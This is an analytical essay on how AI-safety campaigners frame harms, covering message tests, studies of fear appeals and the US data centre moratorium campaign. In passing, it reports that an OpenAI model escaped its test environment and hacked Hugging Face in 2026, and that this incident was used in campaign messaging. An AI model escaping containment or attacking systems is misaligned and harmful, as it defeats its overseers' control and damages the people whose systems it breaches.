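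Evidence from real petitions gives less support for using anger. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* (Leach et al., 2025) analysed almost 1.3 million posts on X linking to Change.org petitions. Posts that expressed outrage got more likes and reposts, which helped petitions collect signatures by reaching more people. Once the researchers accounted for that extra reach, outrage was associated with fewer signatures, while language about helping others, belonging to a group or being able to make a difference was associated with more. This finding and the British trial's can both be true, because Leach et al. studied anger expressed in the message and the trial studied anger felt by the reader. Campaigners might therefore want to present facts that make readers angry without expressing anger themselves.

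The founder also argues that the British ranking matches what happens outside surveys. About 300 people came to PauseAI's London protest in February 2026, then its largest, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair because marching takes far more effort than signing, and because the Pennsylvania residents were trying to influence a single local decision and could see that they might win. By November, PauseAI's London march had grown to about 1,000 people, and the group had not dropped its message about extinction.

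### Who ran the tests

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants to make responsible AI a public priority. Their co-authors came from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In a footnote, they count themselves among the people moved to act by "early warnings of mortal danger", but they suspect that such people are unusual. They think warnings of extinction fail with everyone else partly because people avoid thinking about death.

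Their plan is to campaign on jobs and children, and to use the resulting pressure to win safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and transparency rules. All of these could also help prevent a catastrophe. They compare this to environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually became one agenda. They admit the plan could stall after winning only a shallow measure, such as an age limit for chatbots.

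Their list of measures does not include a pause, so their results are more directly useful to someone who wants audits than to someone who wants training to stop. Before presenting the test, they had argued at length that extinction messages don't work, and their own team wrote the extinction messages. They kept all 18 messages similar in length, which helps, but a fairer test would let people like Nate Soares write the ones about extinction.

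Social Change Lab wanted its trial to give campaigners and their funders evidence they could use immediately. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects ask donors for money, it described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. It asked for $52,750, about a quarter of it to recruit participants in Britain and the United States. In an earlier report, quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the lab had concluded that most advocacy was aimed at insiders and "disconnected from broader public energy".

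The environmental message won in a test run by Social Change Lab, which has close ties to the climate movement. Its founder worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, and the lab listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. But random assignment and preregistration leave researchers much less room to bias a result, and the lab's proposal gave job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risks as examples of harms to test, not the environment. Any bias would more likely be in how the messages were written, if the lab's staff found it easier to write well about a subject they knew.

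### Why jobs led in one test and trailed in the other

The two rankings look less contradictory side by side:

| Harm | US test: rank out of six themes | British trial: index score |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | 1 | 58 |
| Children | 2 | not tested separately |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3 | not reported |
| Relationships | not tested | 38 |
| Mental health and inequality | 4 and 5, order unclear | not reported |
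| Extinction or existential risk | 6 | 14 |

Only jobs and extinction have results in both tests, and jobs beat extinction both times. Data centres beat jobs in Britain but were missing from the American test. If Trippenbach and colleagues had included three messages about data centres, jobs might well have come second there too. The harm that came second in America had no category of its own in Britain, where the founder suspects that relationships would have scored much higher if the text had been about children and AI companions.

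This probably explains most of the apparent conflict, but 58 is still low for a harm that topped the American list. One possible reason is that people can find a message compelling, and pick it in a MaxDiff test, without wanting to do anything political about the harm. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position.

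Environmental harm is different because nobody can deal with it alone. A person can learn a new skill, but to get the air cleaned up or electricity demand lowered, they have to ask somebody in power to act.

People are also not very good at predicting what will move them. Ganga Shreedhar and two colleagues tested climate messages on social media with 350,000 people, as described in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. The people they asked said a gentle, polite message would motivate them, but in practice urgent messages that told people what to do, with pictures of floods close to home, worked better. This is a reason for caution about MaxDiff, which records what people say is compelling. It also gives some support to the view that nearby harms work, since the nearby floods got people to respond.

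The British trial partly shares this problem, because much of it also measured what people said they would do. Only the petition avoids it, which is another reason a breakdown of the signatures by harm would be useful.

The two countries also differ. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the strength of the jobs theme to inflation and the rising cost of living in the United States, and note that labour protections are generally stronger in Europe. Many Americans also get their health insurance through an employer, so losing a job can mean losing insurance as well as pay. A British worker might fear redundancy just as much but have less to lose from it. It's hard to know how much these differences matter without running the same test in both countries, as Social Change Lab had hoped to do.

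The tests also differed in message length. The Americans saw about a sentence at a time, which could have hurt the extinction message most, because a single sentence has room for the conclusion but not the argument. But extinction still came last among the British participants, who had time to read. This counts against the idea that people reject the message only because they haven't heard the reasoning. However, reading a text is not much like attending a ControlAI briefing, where listeners can ask questions.

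Timing affects both results. The founder reports that anger about child safety surged in participants' written answers during the week when people were using Grok, a chatbot on X, to make fake nude pictures. Both tests took place before the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 and Jacob Coxon's resignation in September, after which PauseAI's sign-ups jumped. If someone repeated the tests today, extinction might still come last, but not necessarily by the same margin.

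### The people Seismic thinks will act

In June 2025, before the message test, Seismic ran a much larger survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports the results.

AI ranked low when people listed the problems they thought important, behind war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But when asked about AI specifically, 60 percent were concerned about its effect on human relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 69 percent worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Only 31 percent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average.

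Relationships ranked slightly above jobs as a source of concern in the Seismic survey, but well below jobs in the British trial of willingness to act. The samples and questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if concern about a harm doesn't predict willingness to act on it.

Trippenbach and colleagues take these results to mean that most people see AI as one more thing that makes life less secure, alongside rising costs and institutions they don't trust, rather than as a separate problem. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a British survey of 2,774 adults with accompanying focus groups, found the same attitude. It quotes a former teacher from Lancashire saying of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

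This might also explain why messages about environmental harm did so well. People already ranked climate change above AI among their concerns, so a message that connects the two starts with a problem they care about. Messages about jobs should likewise benefit from worries about unemployment, as they seem to have done in America.

Seismic also tried to find out who was most likely to act. It asked respondents to place themselves between two opposing statements, for 15 pairs of statements. Its analysts combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller number of scales, then used a statistical model to group people with similar positions. They settled on 20 clusters and singled out five whose members were both unusually worried about some aspect of AI and unusually likely to take part in civic life. The message-test paper concentrates on two of those five.

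"Tech-Positive Urbanites" number an estimated 20.2 million across the five countries. They are well educated, often have mid-level office jobs, use AI heavily and protest far more than the average citizen. They are twice as likely as other people to think that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work.

"World Guardians", about 31.2 million people, are somewhat older, richer and more socially progressive. They vote, sign petitions and follow the news. Most don't feel their own jobs are at risk, but they worry about future generations, climate change and AI making decisions in war. Sixty percent think AI has too little regulation, more than in any other cluster.

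These descriptions could help a campaign decide how to reach each group. The first might be found in an office district at lunchtime, and the second might respond to an email from a charity they already support. But nobody has published how either group ranked the 18 messages. The authors infer from the survey that both groups would respond to messages about jobs or relationships, which is plausible for the Urbanites. But the Guardians seem to think more about society than about their own prospects, so they might be more open than most people to a message about catastrophe.

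This matters because mobilisation depends on a minority. If the few people who join groups and go to meetings prefer a message about extinction, it will attract more of them than a message about jobs, even if the jobs message wins a national test because people who never sign anything prefer it. PauseAI Global's leaders are more or less relying on this. Testing the 18 messages on Seismic's five groups would be a cheap way to find out whether they are right.

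### Is fear of losing control fading?

As another argument against leading with extinction, the founder claims that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years, and credits the finding to Seismic. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same Seismic report as one source for their statement that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60 percent. The two claims can't both be right if they describe the same question.

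Seismic did its fieldwork in a single month, so it can't have measured a two-year fall by itself. The 67 percent would have to come from an earlier survey, possibly the British government's international survey of 2023, which Trippenbach and colleagues also cite. Two surveys can easily differ this much without anyone changing their mind, because people usually express more concern when they rate each risk in turn than when they pick their main worries from a list. The polls that the Future of Life Institute published or cited in 2025 had a similar gap, with far more Americans calling extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI than saying it concerned them.

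The founder's figures deserve less trust than the paper's for several reasons. Two of the paper's authors work for Seismic and should know what its survey found. They were also arguing against extinction messages, so they would very likely have reported a collapse in concern, which would have helped their case. The founder elsewhere reports that 70 percent of people in Seismic's research want humans kept in control of decisions, which is a little odd if only 36 percent fear losing control. The founder also gets another part of the paper wrong, describing one of its psychological barriers as the lack of a hero or victim when the barrier is a lack of personal experience.

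But "around 60 percent" doesn't establish a trend either, because it comes from various polls that may have asked different questions. Pollsters would need to ask similar samples the same question in both years to show whether concern had fallen or held steady. Until then, campaigners who want to drop extinction from their message can cite its poor results in the two message tests, but they shouldn't claim that the public has stopped worrying about losing control.

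### Using more than one harm

Both tests compared the harms with each other, but a speaker with several minutes can use more than one. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen, so researchers can see which moments they like.

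The story that worked with all four groups started with present problems, including jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and ended with the catastrophes that might follow. Extinction's last place in the rankings may therefore be more a reason to mention it late in a speech than to leave it out. PauseAI's guide for spokespeople recommends much the same order.

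The Hugging Face incident probably explains much of the response, because it gave the speaker a real event to connect a chatbot in someone's home with a system out of control. Participants in the two ranking tests had no such example. But Engagious was testing support for "safety guardrails", which are much easier to like than a pause, and focus groups are too small to show how common a reaction is. Listeners who turned up the dial at the end might have been responding to the catastrophe or still thinking about their jobs.

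## Experiments on how people respond to extinction messages

Unlike the two rankings, a ControlAI briefing or Soares's book presents the extinction case at length and on its own. Experiments with this kind of presentation are more encouraging for campaigners who want to talk about extinction. But most of them are small, and those about AI recorded people's opinions and intentions, not what they later did.

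### Why people might refuse to listen

Trippenbach and colleagues think extinction messages do badly for psychological reasons. They set out to explain why three years of widely covered warnings about AI from prominent people had not led to a mass movement. Public searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the two open letters of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The contrast is striking, though search data is a rough guide, since someone frightened by Geoffrey Hinton might well search for his name instead.

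Trippenbach and colleagues propose three barriers: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find it hard to believe that AI could become dangerous quickly, and they struggle to engage with a threat unconnected to their own lives. In a footnote, they suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message, in which case better writing would not help.

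### Reminders of death

The claim about death comes from terror management theory, which psychologists proposed in 1986. According to the theory, knowing that we will die causes anxiety, and we protect ourselves by clinging to our culture's values and our self-esteem. In a 1994 experiment, researchers asked some Americans to imagine their own death and others to imagine watching television. Everyone then compared a writer who praised the United States with one who criticised it. Those who had imagined dying preferred the patriotic writer more strongly. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention, then sets off the same defences, so most people dismiss it.

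A 2010 meta-analysis found that reminders of death had a large average effect, 0.82 standard deviations. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports the results of 21 American laboratories that repeated a 1994 experiment on these reminders with more than 2,200 people. About half the laboratories followed a procedure that specialists in the theory had helped to write, and the others designed their own. Neither group found the effect.

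The overall difference in patriotism between people who had thought about death and people who hadn't was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. If that estimate is right, the average person in the first group was more patriotic than about 53 percent of the second, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference.

Three psychologists, including a co-author of the 1994 experiment, objected that some laboratories had tested fewer than the 40 people per condition that the project's plan required. When they excluded those smaller samples, they found the effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include, most of which gave evidence against an effect. Klein and colleagues still allowed that the effect might exist in some political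 climates, since they had collected their data in the months around Donald Trump's election in 2016.

Other evidence also counts against the theory. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported more failed replications. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of a related claim, that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34, but it fell to between −0.36 and 0.15, depending on the method, after correcting for researchers' and journals' tendency to favour positive results.

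In *Registered Replication Report* (2025), Rife, Lambert and colleagues looked more directly at whether people push thoughts of death away. In 22 laboratories, 3,447 students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some then filled in words with missing letters, such as COFF _ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced slightly more death-related words, an extra 0.17 out of a possible six. They also produced more of these words straight away than after a delay. Many researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would suppress the thoughts at first.

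The claim that a reminder of death makes people defensive, and so leads them to reject the warning, relies on an effect that researchers have struggled to find in large replications. People may still dislike hearing about extinction. These experiments measured patriotism and answers to word puzzles, not whether someone keeps reading a leaflet, and many families avoid talking about death even when a relative has cancer.

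Even if the effect is real, it needn't hurt the campaign. The theory holds that thinking about death makes people defend what they already believe. More Americans have a negative impression of AI than a positive one, and thinking about death might make them more hostile to AI companies.

### Exponential growth and personal experience

The evidence that people misjudge exponential growth is much better. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975, including one in which highly educated people who knew about the bias still showed it. Something that doubles every six months grows to 1,024 times its original size in five years, but a person who expects the first increase to repeat every six months would guess 11 times.

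Those experiments did not test whether this explains the failure of extinction messages. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people can't appreciate how urgent the danger is unless they understand that AI might speed up its own development. They think a lack of this understanding limited the impact of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that describes such a runaway process. The scenario got press attention, but they believe most people found it unrealistic.

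However, the central argument for extinction risk does not depend on how quickly AI advances. A listener who expects superintelligence in 2080 can still accept that nobody would be able to control it. They would be less likely to support a pause this year, so the bias affects support for a pause more than belief in the risk. The bias should also weaken warnings that the next few models will replace most office workers, so it can't easily explain why Americans preferred messages about jobs. A speaker can partly avoid the problem by comparing what AI could do two years ago with what it can do now, which doesn't require the listener to extrapolate.

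The argument about personal experience relies on the self-reference effect, which Trippenbach and colleagues define as people's tendency to remember information better when they relate it to themselves. This effect would help a parent remember a story about a teenager and a chatbot, but Trippenbach and colleagues don't explain why remembering the story would lead the parent to write to a senator about it.

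*The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, moved public opinion although hardly any of its viewers had been through a nuclear attack. One proposed explanation is that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many millions of people could remember the bombing of their own cities in the Second World War. Films about AI, such as *The Terminator*, also provide images, but they make the danger look like entertainment.

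This reply is reasonable, but it means that the barrier can fall when real events give people something to refer to, which may be happening. Since 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such dangers, has been asking Americans to list three things that could cause human extinction within a century. It counts anyone who mentions AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk from AI. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported that this share rose from 24 percent in December 2025 to 34 percent after the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026.

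The Observatory recruited only about 300 people for each survey, through a paid survey site, and warned against reading much into the 34 percent by itself. Someone who lists AI also may not worry much about it. Still, more people now seem to connect AI with extinction without prompting.

### A threat and something to do about it

Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether to frighten people, and they have much more evidence than AI campaigners do. One meta-analysis pooled 127 papers, with over 27,000 participants, and found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who saw the frightening message would score higher than about 61 percent of those who didn't. The messages worked better when they included efficacy statements, which tell people that the recommended action works and that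 they can take it. A related analysis found that fear appeals also work better when people only have to act once, as they do when signing a petition.

*Threatening communication* was much stricter, counting only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately and measured what people did rather than what they intended. Only six qualified, which is a small sample. In those six, a stronger threat changed behaviour only if the message also offered an effective remedy (an effect of 0.31), and a better remedy helped only if the threat was high (0.71). The two analyses reached different conclusions about whether fear works by itself, but both found that it works better with a remedy.

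It is harder for a campaign about AI than for one about smoking to offer frightened people an effective response. A smoker who fears cancer can stop smoking, but a person who fears superintelligence can't stop a training run. The campaigner has to persuade that person that a pause would make them safer and that their signature would help bring one about. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states a threat and implies a remedy, that nobody should build it, but gives the reader nothing to do.

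### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

A master's student at Oxford ran an experiment with 1,200 Americans to test these ideas using messages about AI. The student randomly assigned them to a control group or to read one of three versions of an article. All three versions said that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, because bad actors misused them or people lost control of them. The fearful version covered only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

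The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. Two percent of the control group gave existential risk the top score on a 7-point scale, compared with 9 percent of those who read the fearful article. If the groups were of equal size, that is about 6 people compared with about 27, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The share of fearful-article readers who gave the lowest score was a third of the control group's. Readers also found the fearful article less credible, which somewhat reduced its effect.

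The student then asked about two policies. The first was a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Readers of all three articles supported the agency more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance, so this is weak evidence that hope persuades people better than fear. The hopeful article seems to have done well because its readers thought regulation would work. Readers who felt more afraid were also more likely to want regulation, whichever article they had read.

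The fearful article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. This makes sense, because an article about clever people making progress on safety gives readers a reason to let them continue. Campaigners who want a regulator can use a hopeful message, but the same message may reduce support for a pause.

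*The Wages of Fear?* (McQueen, 2018) reached a similar view about climate change by philosophical argument. It held that fear can be a rational response that moves people to act, and that appeals to hope have serious drawbacks as motivation.

The Oxford experiment has the great advantage of a control group, but it used only one article per emotion. The student who wrote all the articles acknowledged that they may have differed in ways other than emotion, such as clarity, and that the experiment tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The findings about emotions are less secure than those about the articles, because the student could randomly assign which article participants read but not what they felt.

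Both the fearful and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months. The Oxford results don't contradict Klandermans's finding that fear keeps people away from protests, because fear might well make someone support a pause in a survey and still keep them from marching for one.

The fear appeal research suggests that a pause campaign should pair the danger with an explanation of how a pause would work, how inspectors could check it and why China might agree. None of the articles quite did this. The mixed article offered hope, but only about reducing the risk in general.

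### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book. He talked for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a science educator in the physics department, before taking questions. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience answered the same survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results.

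About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed both surveys. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, which overstates the change, because people chose between seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent, and a few people moving up a range could shift the median by 20 points. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

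Kestin and Soares also asked people how much they had heard about the subject before that day:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

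The table omits one person, who had heard nothing at all. The fall among self-described experts came from two people, so it could easily be chance.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and before Soares spoke, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey, only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement. The results therefore can't show how a random American, or even a random Harvard student, would react.

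There was also no control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from other influences, such as Soares's manner, the mood of the audience or a wish to be polite to the speaker. Anonymous answers reduce the pressure to be polite but don't remove it. A second audience that heard a talk on another subject, or one arguing the opposite case, would have helped. In addition, 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If none of them changed their minds, the share who raised their estimate drops from 33 percent to 22 percent.

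The comparison between newcomers and experienced listeners is more useful because both groups attended the same event. They also began with similar estimates, so newcomers didn't simply have more room to raise them. The comparison suggests that the case persuades people most when it is new to them, and that people who have heard it many times have mostly made up their minds.

Newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people really had changed their minds. A sceptic could reply that listening to a fluent speaker for an hour tends to make people overconfident, and Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

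For a campaigner, the survey is best read as evidence against the strongest claims about psychological barriers, since at least some people who know little about the subject can sit through an hour on human extinction without disengaging. Nobody asked the audience whether they wanted a pause, or checked whether they took any action the following week.

### The early media studies

Before these experiments, the best evidence came from the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023). In ten surveys of 50 people each, Americans and Dutch people read or watched a news item about the danger from AI, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. Videos raised estimates more than articles did.

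The Existential Risk Observatory ran a second round with Americans in April 2023, just after the Future of Life Institute's letter. According to the Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article calling for AI development to be shut down raised estimates of the danger most, by 11 points. Another Time article on the same danger raised them by about 4 points.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* shows a different pattern in support for a six-month pause. Across all the items, the share who said laboratories should pause rose from 24 to 39 percent. The highest figure, 54 percent, came after a CNN item with Stuart Russell and a CNBC item with Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, both of which argued specifically for a pause. The research on fear and remedies would lead us to expect this, but with 50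 people per item, the margin of error on the 54 percent is about 14 points.

Neither round had a control group, and participants answered the same questions twice within minutes, so many would have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The survey site's users also leaned heavily Democratic. That may be why items from Fox News, which fewer of them trusted, did relatively badly. A pilot study by Noah Wilson is weaker still, because it relied on readers to report how much their views had changed. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52 percent said they were moderately or much more concerned.

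These results are now dated. In December 2022, only 7 percent of participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction before seeing any of the items, so the news was unfamiliar to nearly all of them. If the Harvard pattern holds more widely, the same items would affect people less today.

The studies also started an argument about ethics. In the comments on the first one, a reader who was planning a similar project objected to measuring success by how many people "now have a new nightmare to stress them out". The Existential Risk Observatory replied that people can handle difficult emotions and have a right to know. It added that hardly anyone wishes they had not been told about climate change in the nineties.

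That is a good answer for people who think the danger is real, but those who don't would say the campaign is frightening people over nothing. Even campaigners who are sure of the danger have a practical reason to be careful, because research on fear appeals gives little support for frightening people without offering them something useful to do.

### Persuading readers and losing the ranking

These results don't conflict with extinction's last place in the two message tests, because the comparisons are different. Suppose 30 percent of people support a pause, and reading about extinction raises this to 40 percent while reading about jobs raises it to 45 percent. An experiment that compares the extinction text with no text would find a 10-point increase, but a ranking of the two texts would put extinction below jobs.

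Outside an experiment, people also choose what to read. Suppose 200 visitors to a news site click on an article about extinction and 600 click on one about jobs. If the first persuades 10% of its readers to support a pause and the second persuades 15%, the extinction article would produce 20 new supporters and the jobs article 90. The difference in clicks turns a modest gap in persuasiveness into a large gap in supporters. With a lawmaker who has already agreed to a meeting, only persuasiveness matters.

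Attention can't be the whole explanation, since the extinction message also came last in the British trial. But the Oxford student asked about a pause rather than action on AI in general, and found that the most frightening account of catastrophe did best of the three messages. The study didn't test messages about jobs or pollution, so we can't tell whether that account would have done better than them.

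A fairer experiment would randomly assign people to read about extinction, jobs, data centres or nothing, and end every text with the same explanation of how a pause on training would work. Researchers would then ask whether people supported that pause and count how many wrote to their representative. The extinction message might lose again, but it would have a better chance than in a test of which AI message people find most compelling, because a pause on training addresses extinction more directly than the other harms.

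## The campaign to halt data centre construction

In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000 where these meetings usually drew about three people. They opposed a billion-dollar data centre reportedly intended for Meta. Over a hundred of them spoke, the session ran past two in the morning, and almost two-thirds of the speakers brought up water, according to Understanding AI. The crowd was at least as big as that of the largest American AI safety protest the following March.

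Complaints about water, electricity bills and land led several American cities and counties to ban data centre construction before environmental harm came top in Social Change Lab's British trial. People who want a pause on AI training disagree about whether such bans help them.

### From town meetings to Congress

In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, became one of the first American cities to ban data centre construction for a year, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Two months later, the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium on approving and building large data centres. The group thought it was probably the first national organisation to do so.

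Food & Water Watch's announcement, *Environmental Group Calls for Nationwide Moratorium on All New Data Centers* (2025), estimated that by 2028 AI data centres could use as much electricity as 28 million households and 720 billion gallons of water a year for cooling, enough for the indoor needs of 18.5 million households. The group's director, Wenonah Hauter, called the industry an "existential threat", meaning a threat to communities short of water and power. The announcement doesn't mention any danger from AI models themselves.

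In December 2025 Food & Water Watch organised a letter to Congress making the same demand. More than 230 groups signed it, according to NYC-DSA Tech Action's *National Data Center Moratorium*. The sign-up page, *National Data Center Moratorium Now!*, lists five harms: electricity use, water use, climate change, electricity costs and job losses. Job losses, listed last, are the only harm that comes from what AI does rather than from the data centres. The only evidence the page gives for them is one AI executive's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

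By June 2026 more than 520 groups had signed a call for a nationwide moratorium on AI data centre construction, and a new coalition was sharing money and members with local campaigns. Statements in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) suggest that the signatories want the moratorium for different purposes. Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch wanted time to consider "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. Third Act, a climate and democracy group, wanted time "to get it right". The two groups could easily disagree about a data centre that ran on solar power and recycled water.

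### One building, several complaints

According to Yoder (2026), in *Climate activists take on a new foe*, climate activists joined these fights while climate action was stalling, and their movement found new energy in the local campaigns. They argue that data centres keep fossil fuel plants running. According to the December letter, data centres get 56 percent of their electricity from fossil fuels.

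Local opponents mention water most often, according to an analysis of press reports that Understanding AI cites, but they also often raise electricity bills. In Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), Jamil Davis, who canvassed in northern Florida for Black Voters Matter, said people brought up utility bills and data centres "almost every time" he knocked on a door. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident quoted by Fortune (2026), said the cost of upgrading a utility's network for a data centre "doesn't go to the developer" but "to the people".

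Other campaigners complain less about pollution or bills than about not being consulted. Capital B describes the fight as part of a long struggle against environmental racism, in which Black activists have demanded a say over whether polluting facilities are built near them. Amy Kremer, a conservative organiser who helped lead the Tea Party movement, makes much the same complaint. She told Reuters that people "just woke up one day" to learn that a monstrosity was coming (*Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States*, 2026).

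Campaigners also object to the tax breaks that many states give data centres. These can make residents feel that they are paying for the centres twice, once through their taxes and again through their bills. Good Jobs First, which monitors government deals with companies, signed the June letter. Politicians in both parties have since proposed withdrawing some of the tax breaks.

Campaigners in Europe have given a longer list of reasons. TechRadar's *Europe-wide protests call to 'stop dirty data centers' following mounting opposition* (2026) reported that in November 2026 more than 100 organisations in 15 countries called for a moratorium on building large data centres, citing jobs, bills, water, mental health, surveillance and electronic waste.

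### Conservatives against data centres, and against a moratorium

Kremer chairs Humans First, which held the first nationwide day of protest against data centres on 18 July 2026. The 142 protests took place in 42 states, with 18 in Texas, the most of any state. Organisers demanded openness from developers, protection for local resources, well-paid union jobs, and penalties for developers who break promises.

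The protesters did not demand a moratorium on construction. Humans First's *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* calls the group "pro-innovation" and rejects a national moratorium, but defends the right of each community and state to protect itself. This position is consistent with distrust of Washington, since a national ban would overrule a town that wanted a data centre. The biggest co-ordinated protest against data centres so far therefore can't count as support for Sanders's bill or Food & Water Watch's demand.

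Humans First also worries about AI itself. When Kremer announced the protest, she objected to both the data centres and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). The group's website lists seven risks of AI, starting with mass surveillance and job loss and ending with existential risk.

Some of the industry's defenders treated Humans First as a front. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* reported that the investor Marc Andreessen had shared a thread alleging that it was really a socialist group. The thread cited an article that instead accused effective altruists of using the group to infiltrate the right. Whoever is behind the group, polls show that many Republicans dislike data centres.

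### A bill with a condition for everyone

Senator Sanders tried to connect these complaints to human survival. The U.S. Senate text of his bill with Representative Ocasio-Cortez opens with ten warnings, most of them quotations from technology executives. Six are about job losses. Only Geoffrey Hinton's gives a probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and only the last, about a Meta data centre in Louisiana, mentions electricity. The findings also quote the March 2023 open letter at length, as well as the 2025 call to ban superintelligence.

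Household bills, the environment and the neighbours come up when the bill sets out how the moratorium on construction could end. Congress would first have to pass laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews AI products before release, so that they don't threaten workers' wellbeing, civil rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the gains, with policies to prevent AI from displacing them;
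- new data centres don't raise bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject each project.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill includes a condition for each group in the coalition, and Congress has to meet all of them before construction can restart. Anton Leicht feared that a broad coalition would drop the issue of extinction once negotiations began, but lawmakers couldn't satisfy this bill just by protecting electricity customers. However, any later Congress could repeal the law, and the conditions are so demanding that it would have a good excuse. For instance, nobody knows how to guarantee that AI will displace no workers.

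Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June 2026. The U.S. Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that the bill had gained little support by July, partly because members of both parties feared losing ground to China. By then, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, had also called for a national moratorium on data centres.

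### What the states did

State politicians have had more success with narrower measures. This is how the main ones stood in early December 2026:

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Building or upgrading sites that run AI at scale, or dense sites over 20 megawatts | When Congress passes laws meeting all the conditions | In committee |
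| Maine bill | Permits for data centres above a set size | November 2027 | Governor vetoed it in April |
| New York bill | Permits for sites over 20 megawatts | After one year | Passed in June; on its way to the governor |
| New York executive order | State environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | When the state finishes new standards, within a year | In force since July |
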